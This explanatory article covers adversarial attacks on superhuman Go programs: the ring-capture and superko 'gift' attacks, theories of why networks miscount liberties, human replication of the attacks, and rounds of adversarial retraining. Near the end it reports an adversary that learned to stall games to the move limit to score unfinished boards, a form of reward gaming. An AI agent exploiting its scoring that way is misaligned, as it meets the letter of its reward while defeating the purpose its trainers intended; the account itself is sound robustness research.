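KataGo still had plenty of time to rescue the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had been playing for only a few months might have found one of the moves that would have saved it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 the ring could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

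In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture, when it is normally too late to save the game. Pelrine examined 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo when it was using relatively little search, and found that KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average about six moves before the ring could be captured.

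The estimate can also swing back and forth. In a different game, against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning went from nearly 100% to nearly 0% with the same stones at stake. An uncertain player might have put its chance at 60%. KataGo's network evidently had no signal that these positions were unfamiliar. The next section covers Wu's suggested explanation, which concerns how the network counts the liberties of a ring.

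Pelrine studied ten games that the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Sometimes this happened because the adversary's search predicted the reply from KataGo's network alone, which would have ignored the danger. KataGo was using search as well, and defended the ring. In the other six games, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though mostly with moves that it might have played anyway to finish off a won game.

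When the attack fails, the adversary usually loses heavily, because it has given up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games, includes two games that the adversary lost to KataGo with ten million visits, by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

### How much more search helps

The adversary's win rate fell from 97% to 72% as KataGo's search increased from 4,096 visits to ten million, so search does help, but not necessarily by making KataGo better at judging rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this with a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which are poisonous.

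To distinguish between these explanations, Pelrine chose ten positions, each KataGo's last chance to save a game it had lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. The adversary played no part in this test, so the improvement must have come from KataGo itself.

Those positions came from an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo using at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against up to 131,072. When it beat KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six in the earlier games. Two extra moves greatly increase the number of sequences KataGo has to search.

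The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and had it search each position with a billion, about a hundred times as much search as programs use in tournaments. It still chose a losing move every time. Five positions is a small sample, and they were probably harder than average because KataGo had already lost those games with a million visits. But they show that for some rings, no realistic amount of search is enough for this network.

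The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more search may have made it slightly worse. It seems to win because it has learned what kind of position to aim for, and looking further ahead with a poor model of KataGo adds little. A more accurate model of KataGo did help. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had made a mistake in a winning position. When it simulated KataGo's search as well as its network, it found the right move in all five, though this took between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits. An attacker could therefore probably achieve higher win rates than those in the table.

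### How the attack changed during training

The adversary began building rings partway through training. Pelrine sampled its games at regular intervals over the 545 million training steps and found three broad phases.

The opponent first learned to beat the small, early KataGo network at the start of its curriculum. He found no consistent strategy in these games. Without search, that network misjudged liberties in many kinds of positions, so there were many ways to beat it.

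By about 220 million steps, the adversary was regularly beating the strongest 2022 network without search. It gave KataGo most of the board, let it form one very large group with few liberties, and surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could capture at any time. KataGo would then fail to protect the group as it ran out of liberties. Often it would fill one of the last two liberties itself to connect some stones, and the adversary would capture the whole group. The group was sometimes a ring, but usually it was not. Even 4,096 visits stopped this attack almost completely, because KataGo could usually still save the group until just before the capture, and a short search was enough to reveal the threat.

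From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly built rings. It struggled for a long time against KataGo with search, and Pelrine thinks this was again because its traps were too short. Close to 500 million steps, it began to produce rings that were doomed several moves before the capture and started to win consistently against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

An attack that worked on one KataGo network often failed on another. The adversary's early methods, which beat the first network in the curriculum, did poorly against later ones, presumably because further training had improved KataGo's ability to count liberties in ordinary positions. More surprisingly, as the adversary got better at beating the strong networks, its win rate against the weak early network fell.

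Pelrine's explanation is that the weak network defended more. The later attacks relied on KataGo ignoring threats when it was far ahead, which is usually correct. The early network, like human beginners, often answered threats it could have ignored. Some of those moves happened to save the group that the adversary was trying to capture, though the network probably had not detected the trap.

The first adversary, which used the passing trick, showed the same pattern. As it trained against the strongest network, its win rate against the network from a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions of KataGo have their own weaknesses. Ordinary training can evidently remove one weakness while leaving or creating another.

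### A winner that loses to beginners

The adversary is very bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat the final ring-building adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time.

The researchers also put the ring-building adversary on a public Go server for a month, which gave stronger evidence than two games by one person. It played over 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

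When the adversary played humans, its search still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the attack carried over poorly even to other versions of KataGo.

Two links in the cycle are therefore well supported, since the adversary beats KataGo and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. The third, that KataGo beats professionals, relied on an indirect estimate for this network. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and linked it to KataGo through games between programs. This assumes that ratings are transitive, which the adversary shows can fail, but the assumption is reasonable for players who are all trying to play good Go. In July 2026 the world's top player needed a two-stone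 head start to beat a later version of KataGo, which leaves little doubt that KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary is not just a stronger program.

A person can carry out the attack too. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine beat a newly released KataGo network that was using 100,000 visits per move, and he did so without help from a computer. He also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the same public server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat that program after giving it nine handicap stones, and a professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

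Pelrine's wins help show what kind of failure this is. He followed a plan and adapted it to each game. If the adversary had found only a special sequence of moves, or a pattern of stones that happened to confuse the network, a human could hardly have reproduced it against a different version of KataGo. Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days, but anyone who has read about it can now exploit it without training an adversary. Others have since used the same plan against several other Go programs.

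### How many other weaknesses there might be

A successful attack is unusually solid evidence of a weakness because readers can check it without trusting the training method or any assumption about which positions are typical. The researchers published their game records, so any competent player can replay them and see that KataGo lost a group it could have saved.

After 220 million training steps, the second adversary was winning almost none of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By the end of the same training run, it was winning nearly all of them. Someone who had stopped training at the earlier point could have wrongly reported that KataGo with normal search was robust to a determined attacker.

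The attack doesn't show how many weaknesses KataGo has either. The adversary gets the same reward for every win, so once it can win reliably one way, finding a second way wouldn't increase its reward. This is why it didn't find the rings while the passing trick worked, and it may have missed other weaknesses because the rings work.

The weakness an adversary finds also depends on the weights it starts with. Of two adversaries trained against the patched KataGo, the one that learned to build rings started with random weights, and the one that learned to exploit standoffs started with the weights of an early KataGo network. The standoffs are a special case, because the patch itself had created that weakness, but the comparison still shows that two adversaries trained against the same program can learn quite different attacks.

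KataGo's developers have since trained it on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that new adversaries still beat it by capturing rings of a different shape. Rings may be by far the largest weakness left, or the adversaries' training may have explored few other strategies, because it started from an adversary that could already build rings.

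## Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones, and which other programs do too

KataGo's game code keeps an exact count of every group's liberties because it has to remove captured stones, but its neural network receives only part of this information. The inputs Wu lists mark stones whose groups have one, two or three liberties. The network has to compute any higher number, and a large ring in the middle of a fight often has more than three.

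### Counting by passing numbers along

KataGo's network is convolutional. Each layer calculates a set of numbers for every point on the board from the previous layer's numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone therefore reaches a point through many small steps, which David Wu compares to a game of telephone. Some layers also pool information from the whole board, but this summary doesn't show which distant liberties belong to which group.

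Wu thinks training led the network to the easiest way of counting under these conditions. At each stone, the network takes the number arriving from one side, adds the liberties next to that stone, and passes the total to the other side.

As a simplified illustration, take an invented chain of 11 stones that bends almost into a ring, with an enemy stone in the gap between its ends. The chain has four liberties, each next to a different stone. Let *e(i)* be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and let *m*ₜ*(i)* be the number that has reached stone *i* from the stone before it after *t* steps, starting from zero. Then

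$$m_t(i) = e(i-1) + m_{t-1}(i-1)$$

A second stream of numbers runs the other way. In the open chain, each stream starts at one end, so its numbers stop growing once it has covered the whole chain. A stone in the middle might receive 1 from its left and 2 from its right and have one liberty of its own, for a correct total of 4.

Replacing the enemy stone with a twelfth stone of the chain's own colour closes the ring without adding a liberty. After 12 steps, the numbers have travelled all the way round, and the totals begin to include the same liberties again. The table shows the total at a stone that has no liberties of its own.

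| Steps | Open chain | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 |
| 36 | 4 | 24 |

If the enemy stones around the ring have six liberties, a ring with four will probably lose the race to capture, but a ring with 24 would win it easily. This example shows why a ring would look much safer than it is. The exact figures are only illustrative, because a real network works with approximate quantities and may not pass them on at every layer.

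A correct count has to recognise liberties it has already included. If *E(s)* is the set of empty points next to stone *s*, the number of liberties of a group *G* is the size of the combined set:

$$L(G) = \left|\bigcup_{s\in G} E(s)\right|$$

A programmer would usually count liberties by marking each stone on the first visit and never going back to a marked one, which gives four for both shapes. To do the same, the network would have to pass along some record of which liberties each number included, which would use more of its capacity. Large rings are so rare in ordinary games that, in Wu's view, training put almost no pressure on the network to learn the better method. Small rings are common, and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

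Wu said in 2023 that he was more than 70% confident that the main cause was the combination of a convolutional network and a shortage of rings in the data. He was less committed to the details of this explanation.

### Liberties or eyes

One explanation is that KataGo overcounts a ring's liberties, but the details may well need changing. KataGo often rates a ring as safe until a move or so before its capture. By then the ring has three liberties or fewer, so the network's input already contains the correct number, and overcounting can't fully explain a mistake that lasts this long.

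Wu has since suggested looking at eyes instead. In the discussion under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of the program Leela Zero, he says his tests point to the same kind of mistake with eyes, and that this mistake should be easier to detect. If part of an eye count travels round a ring more than once, the network could count one eye as two and evaluate the group as impossible to capture. A living group may have only two liberties, one in each eye, so an input showing two liberties would be consistent with that evaluation. This would explain the late collapse better than a liberty count does.

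Rings also make eyes hard to judge, which is a separate problem from double counting. Players call an eye false if the stones around it belong to separate groups, because the opponent can capture one group and destroy the eye. In a ring, the stones on either side of such a point may be connected the long way round, which makes the eye real. Wang and colleagues quote Wu as saying that the positions he added to KataGo's training included these eyes, which look false but are real. A network that judges eyes only by the nearby stones would make the opposite error and rate a safe ring as weak.

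Developers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the network the exact liberty count of every group, as they once gave it information about ladders. If the network still misjudged rings just as badly, miscounted liberties would be an unlikely cause.

### Breaking the ring

When Wu first proposed his hypothesis, a reader objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because the failures appear only when there is also a large ring.

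He had tested this by editing positions. In one version, a group surrounded enemy stones and linked back to itself, forming a ring. In others, the enemy stones were still trapped, but the surrounding stones no longer formed a connected ring. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a ring and judged the others correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the stones inside.

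The pairs of positions that Wang and colleagues built, which differ by a stone or two, support the same conclusion. Besides the hand-built pair described earlier, one pair comes from a game that Pelrine played against KataGo, where changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The ring is dead in both versions, the best next move is the same, and the score changes by at most one point, yet many KataGo networks evaluate the two positions very differently.

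These edits are strong evidence about what triggers the mistake but weaker evidence that repeated counting causes it, because other methods could also fail on closed loops. For example, a network might have learned that a group surrounding a lot of space is usually safe.

### What changes inside the network

To find where the mistake arises, Wang and colleagues examined the numbers inside the network while it evaluated rings without search. They compared nine networks from the same training run: the strongest network of 2022, four earlier ones and four later ones. The two latest had trained on ring positions and judged some of them more accurately.

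On a ring position from Pelrine's game, the networks produced nearly the same numbers in the early layers. The most recent network began to differ slightly after layer 11 and markedly around layers 16 to 22. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids of numbers) differed across the entire board.

The researchers then compared how the 2022 network processed two positions, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken. The same channels at layer 26 stood out, and they did so more faintly when the ring was safe in any case. As a control, the researchers took a position whose ring was already broken and moved a stone that affected neither the ring nor the state of the game, and the channels showed nothing unusual. The channels therefore appear to respond to rings rather than to any small change on the board.

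This narrows down where to look, but it doesn't show what the network calculates there. The networks already differed several layers earlier, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier mistake, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The channels also change over the whole board, which makes side effects likely. If the network's evaluation of a huge group changes, its estimate of who is winning changes everywhere at once.

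A better test would change the channels directly and see whether the network's judgement of rings improves. Researchers could also look for a quantity that starts as a correct partial count and then grows too large as it travels round the ring. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels but report no such experiments. Another group studied how a Go network handles liberties at around the same time but made little progress.

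### Did KataGo almost learn what a liberty is?

Wu's hypothesis started an argument about the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that very different learners will all arrive at them. A liberty looks like an ideal example, since Go has simple rules and the concept can be defined in one sentence.

One critic therefore counted KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis. The network had apparently learned a concept that matches the real one in almost every normal game but differs enough for a much weaker player to exploit. Another participant thought it fairer to say that the network had almost learned the natural concept, and that training it to be robust would bring it closer.

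Wu replied that there are two simple ways to count a group's liberties. One is to count the different empty points next to the group. The other is to start at a stone, count its liberties, and add the totals from neighbouring stones of the same colour without turning back, with a correction for empty points that the group touches from several sides. The first is mathematically neater, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no memory of which stones have already been counted. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code that works on branching structures but fails on loops. Ordinary games contain very little data that could distinguish the two methods.

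If Wu is right about what the network computes, the case weakens the claim that learners will converge on the concept that people find simplest. It is less of a problem for the claim that they converge on whatever is simplest for them to compute from their data. "Almost learned" fairly describes how often the two concepts agree, but it also implies that a few good examples would remove the remaining difference. That seems unlikely, because KataGo has since trained on many rings and still loses to new adversaries that build rings of other shapes.

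### Other programs make the same mistake

To test whether KataGo's problem came from something peculiar to its own training, Wang and colleagues had the adversary they had trained against KataGo play two other superhuman programs, without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero's final network, released in February 2021, which used up to 40,000 visits per move. It won 5 of 142 (3.5%) against the final network of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's program from 2019, which used 80,000 visits.

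With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and from 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so there is no good reason to think that one is more vulnerable than the other. The adversary won by capturing rings, and both of its observed win rates are far too high for a player of its general strength. It loses to novices, while a human who beat the world's top-ranked player 3.5% of the time would be somewhere around the top 250 in the world.

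The low win rates are also poor evidence of how well the two programs understand rings, because the adversary's search predicted their moves as if they were KataGo and was continually wrong. Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand and found that all three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo. He suggests in the discussion under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* that the mistake probably carries over to other programs very well even when the attack does not. Programs have different habits earlier in the game, and one that tries hard to maximise its score may be easier to trap because it ignores more of its opponent's moves.

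A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs whose code is not public, misjudging the same kinds of positions. The video did not establish whether anyone could get them into such positions in a real game. Wang and colleagues later reported that people had used the ring plan successfully against FineArt, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the open-source program Sai. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* lists Golaxy among the programs on which the attack works.

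The weakness therefore appears in separately trained programs. But the open-source ones all use the AlphaZero method with convolutional networks, and FineArt and Golaxy probably do too, so the comparison can't show which shared feature is responsible.

### How a person uses the attack

A person can adapt the plan to a new program, which the original adversary could not do. According to *Human games*, Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games (67%) when it used 4,096. The adversary won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero. Nine games is a small sample, and Leela Zero used more search against the adversary, but the difference suggests that Leela Zero is much more vulnerable than the adversary's results indicate.

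Pelrine followed the adversary's plan of building a small group for the program to surround, then encircling the stones that surrounded it. Wang and colleagues add that the attacker needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

In the 100,000-visit game against Leela Zero, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 61. At move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to try to complete the outer encirclement, and he had completed it by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring by capturing one of the groups around it, but it didn't, and it resigned after 199 moves.

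Pelrine beat JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo, after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. In the nine-stone game, the inner group was harder to set up because the program's stones surrounded it from the start. Pelrine had completed his encirclement by move 141, but it had many gaps. The program could easily have made its group safe inside the ring or captured important stones around it. By move 227 it had done neither, and it lost the ring and resigned. The person who posted the Bilibili video appears to have repeated the nine-stone result against several versions of KataGo.

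Shin Jin-seo, a much stronger player than Pelrine, beat a later version of KataGo by playing good Go with a two-stone handicap in his favor, whereas Pelrine gave his opponent a nine-stone handicap.

Pelrine's wins also make the weakness more serious in practice, because he played without access to the programs' networks. Someone could therefore learn an attack from a program that is free to download and use it against a private one.

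### A program without convolution

All the vulnerable programs so far probably used convolutional networks, which Wu hypothesized are partly responsible for the weakness. In 2023, he said he had no idea whether a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models, would do better.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes a program that has KataGo's inputs and outputs but replaces the convolutional layers between them with 16 transformer layers. The network divides the board into patches of two points by two. In every layer, each patch can receive information directly from any other patch, instead of only through its neighbours. The program learned entirely from games against itself, starting with a 4-layer network and moving up to 8 layers and then 16. Training took 563 GPU-days.

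The program, finished in January 2024, is weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation. With 32,768 visits per move, its estimated rating was just below the highest any human had reached, and with 65,536 it was slightly above. It rose to ninth place on the public Go server over 1,000 ranked games.

The vision transformer also played three games against professionals, using 65,536 visits spread over 64 parallel threads, which weakened it slightly. *Vision transformer*, a page with records of its games, reports that it beat Yilun Yang by 12 points. Ryan Li used the Flying Dagger opening to win his first game against it, then lost the second by 4 points. The transformer's developers had left out the special positions that taught KataGo this opening, and the same weakness apparently returned in a completely different type of network. One game is limited evidence, but it suggests that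 this weakness depends more on the training games than on the network's design.

The transformer program also had the ring weakness. The adversary trained against KataGo in 2022 won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program with no extra training. The program was using only 512 visits, far fewer than it needs to match the best humans, so this result shows mainly that the weakness exists. After the researchers trained the adversary for another 409 GPU-days, it won 78% of its games when the program used 65,536 visits.

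The new adversary tends to play in the centre and fill most of the board with stones, and it usually places a small group inside the ring. It also beats a convolutional program that the researchers trained in the same way for comparison, so its success does not depend on anything specific to transformers. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, Wu confirms that this is still an attack on rings and advises against reading much into the particular variant.

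Pelrine also beat the transformer program, again at 65,536 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes this as the easiest of his attacks in that study. He copied the shape of the inner group from games the original adversary had won. He also gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the program could escape only if it detected the danger early.

### Was the transformer too small?

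Letting every patch draw on every other patch removes the problem of distance, but the network still has to determine which stones are connected. A 16-layer network may not be deep enough to do this correctly for a long ring, an objection the researchers raise themselves.

The researchers also tested smaller boards, where a ring is shorter and should be easier to follow. The adversary still beat the transformer program regularly on a 13 by 13 board. The researchers then built a pair of 11 by 11 positions by hand. Black was winning in the position with a ring, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%, and the program correctly favored Black. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the position with the ring correctly.

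This makes a slightly deeper transformer unlikely to solve the problem, though the researchers accept that a much deeper one might. Their experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

More training didn't help either. The transformer became vulnerable early and showed no sign of recovering as it got stronger. The convolutional comparison program followed the same pattern but became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may have a small advantage at a given strength. As with the early KataGo network, the weaker versions may have saved some rings by accident, so the rising loss rate doesn't necessarily mean that the programs got worse at judging rings.

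### Mixing the two designs

Network design does seem to affect how bad the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu (not the Wu who developed KataGo) and colleagues compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human amateurs.

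With the mixed network, the average squared error on rings fell from 2.58 to 1.07. In a test based on 24 games from Wang and colleagues' adversary, the probability of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. The network also recognised ladders more accurately (80% compared with 59%), which fits the idea that it was better at connecting distant parts of the board.

The mixed network was also better at Go in general. With five seconds per move, it won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. Greater overall strength may therefore explain some of the improvement on rings, but the improvement seems too large for that to be the main reason. The test also used games from an adversary that had trained against a different program. An adversary trained against the mixed network might do much better. With the pure transformer, extra training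 took an adversary from winning occasionally to winning reliably.

### The remaining suspects

Convolution is not the sole cause, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* names self-play as a likely candidate. Copies of a program share its mistakes, so they may have little incentive to explore the positions that would expose those mistakes.

This is plausible, and self-play may well explain why KataGo didn't correct the mistake over millions of games. But the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues used for comparison had the same weakness, and it learned only from human games. Its training data reflected the results of games between people who could presumably recognise a ring in danger. So self-play apparently isn't necessary for the weakness either, although a fairly small network trained by imitation is not a close match for KataGo.

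A shortage of rings in the training games fits all these cases better. Large rings are rare in games between humans, and positions where a player has to count a large ring's liberties are even rarer. Large rings are presumably just as rare in the games of every self-play program on the list, including the transformer.

The adversary is also a convolutional network, though much smaller than KataGo's. It learned from games full of rings, and its estimates of who was winning changed far more gradually than KataGo's during the same games. This suggests that a convolutional network can learn to judge rings if it trains on enough of them. However, the adversary could have learned when KataGo tends to lose a ring without learning to count the ring's liberties correctly. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings itself.

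Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because people cope with rings they have hardly ever seen. An amateur who knows the rule about liberties can apply it to any shape by following the stones round and stopping at the starting point. The networks seem to have learned something that gives the right answer on familiar shapes but may not follow the rule on others. This may be a general feature of deep learning, a possibility acknowledged in the transformer study. The Go results can't show whether it is, because every program strong enough to be worth testing relies on a deep neural network.

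## What happens when the weakness is trained away

Training KataGo on more games with rings stopped the attacks this was aimed at, but new adversaries then beat both retrained versions. David Wu began this training in December 2022, and the researchers who had found the weakness later tried a more intensive version. The added games should have fixed the problem if KataGo misjudges rings because it saw so few of them in training.

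### Three measures of robustness

No Go program plays perfectly, so it is unreasonable to expect a repair to prevent every loss. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes three more realistic standards.

A program is *human-robust* if a human of ordinary skill could never consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result by choosing some of its moves, even if an all-knowing observer could interrupt the program at any point and pick the moments for the human to step in. The observer picks the moments because the human could not be expected to know in advance where the program will go wrong.

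The word "intentionally" excludes lucky escapes. Beginners often hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which sometimes ruins a ring attack by accident. They lose that protection once they learn such captures are unnecessary.

A program can fail this test even if it is far stronger than the human over a whole game. To defeat the ring attack, the human only has to capture the small group inside the ring in time, which the researchers say an amateur can almost always do. None of the programs they tested was human-robust.

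Another standard is how much computation it takes to train an adversary that wins. Let *u(π, σ)* be the average score of program *π* against adversary *σ*, as before. The program's robustness at level *p* is the cost of the cheapest adversary that holds it to a score of *p* or less:

$$C_p(\pi)=\min\{\text{training cost of }\sigma \;:\; u(\pi,\sigma)\le p\}$$

The adversary may not use more computation per move than the program does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on the training computation needed to reach a score of *p*. At *p* = 0.5, this limit is never higher than the computation used to train the program itself, because an equally good copy would score half. It is therefore useful to report the adversary's training computation as a share of the program's. If the share is 5%, training the program took 20 times as much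 computation as training an adversary to beat it.

The researchers also measure how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. For comparison, they have the program play a copy of itself whose amount of search stays fixed. If the program needs much more additional search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, search is a poor way to fix that mistake.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

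At first, Wu started only 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as he added more positions that online players had found. The rest of the training continued much as before, which protected KataGo's strength in normal games.

This was enough to stop the original adversary. Wang and colleagues report that it lost all 50 games against the May 2023 network, which used only 32 visits per move. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page of results for that network, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. The June 2022 network had lost every game to the same adversary under those conditions.

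The researchers then resumed training the adversary against the repaired networks, and it learned to win again. The same thing happened with two later versions of KataGo. The table gives the results for the ring-building adversaries, which always used 600 visits per move. The last column shows the extra training each adversary received, except in the first row, where it shows the total because that adversary was trained from scratch.

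| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | 97% | 72% at 10,000,000 visits | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 293 |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, seven of which the adversary won. Against the May 2023 network, the adversary had moved its ring from a corner of the board to the middle of one side.

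The researchers developed an adversary to attack the December 2023 network by training it against each new KataGo network as it came out over several months. This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary had varied its shapes. The researchers suspect that KataGo's added training had left fewer shapes that worked.

Pelrine had trouble copying this attack and needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, which includes his commentary, describes how he finally did it. Near the end, he played a move that threatened to cut off and capture a valuable string of stones attached to the ring, and that also took away one of the ring's liberties. Pelrine suspects that the obvious threat to the string helped, because KataGo might then search less into the danger to the ring.

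In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the training. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 one. The researchers then further trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, this time against the newest one, and it learned to make a much larger, oblong ring. Pelrine copied that attack on his third attempt, beating the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

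The rise in the adversaries' win rates from May 2023 to May 2024 doesn't mean that training on rings made KataGo worse, because each row involves a different adversary and some happened to find better attacks. For example, the adversary with the oblong ring won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically to beat that network won only 27%, even though it had about four times as much extra training. The researchers think it had settled early on a narrow method that was hard to improve.

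### The gift attack

The researchers also found an attack that does not use rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to build rings, because they hoped it would explore more widely. After another 1,697 GPU-days of training, it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

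The attack relies on *positional superko*, a rule that prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier board position. Suppose the adversary has a dead group with one eye, and a single KataGo stone sits where the group might make a second eye.

1. KataGo plays another stone beside the first, leaving the pair with one liberty.
2. The adversary fills that liberty and captures both stones, which are the "gift".
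3. KataGo would like to capture the stone that took them, by playing where its first stone had been. This would return the board to how it looked before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the time it has gained to complete the second eye, and the dead group comes alive.

KataGo could get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere on the board. Once the adversary answered, the board position would be different and the recapture would be legal. When Pelrine copied the attack, he played solidly to leave KataGo as few threats as possible.

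In one game from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the offer was still harmless. After move 263, the adversary had an eye at the top of the board, so another offer there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

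The mistake is odd because the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that superko forbids, but this presumably helps little because the forbidden move comes two turns after the gift.

Wu gives a likely explanation in the discussion under *Beyond the Board*. He thinks the network generalised too far from similar shapes that come up fairly often in real games, where the moves happen in a different order and the sacrifice is harmless. The exact version of the superko rule almost never affects the right move, and the network's predictions stayed the same when he changed the rule in these positions.

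Search stops the gift attack much more easily than the ring attack, because KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine succeeded only when KataGo was not searching at all, and failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. He built the shapes easily, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. For the attack to work, KataGo has to search enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to discover what follows.

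This new weakness probably existed before KataGo trained on rings. When Wu tested older networks on positions from the gift adversary's games, they misjudged them too. The adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only four visits, probably because it had learned to exploit the weakness only in the December 2023 network.

After Wu added gift positions to the training, the same adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The next adversary the researchers trained could already build rings, so its training put little pressure on it to find a new kind of gift. Nobody has reported a determined attempt to revive the gift attack, so it is hard to say whether the patch is complete.

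The gift adversary's own training also went wrong for a while. It learned to prolong games until they reached a limit of about 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins only because the game had stopped. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than any normal loss, and the stalling stopped.

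### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair may have failed because it was too small, since ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's starting positions. It also depended on people noticing each new kind of ring. The researchers wanted to know whether a more intensive, automatic procedure would do better, and they were willing to let KataGo become somewhat weaker in ordinary play.

The training started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. Each round first trained KataGo against the current adversary until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In early trials, a much larger share of games against the adversary had often weakened its normal play considerably.

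Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because their games were still in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played terribly by normal standards. KataGo also stayed vulnerable when it used very little search.

All nine adversaries won by capturing rings. They differed in the ring's position and size, and especially in the group they placed inside it, which was large for some and tiny for others. The researchers expect that a person who could defend against one version could defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn about each one separately.

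The final network, finished in January 2024, lost 59% of its games to the ninth adversary at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also weakened its normal play. The original 2022 network beat the repaired one in 66% of normal games at 4,096 visits each, though the researchers still rate the repaired network as clearly superhuman.

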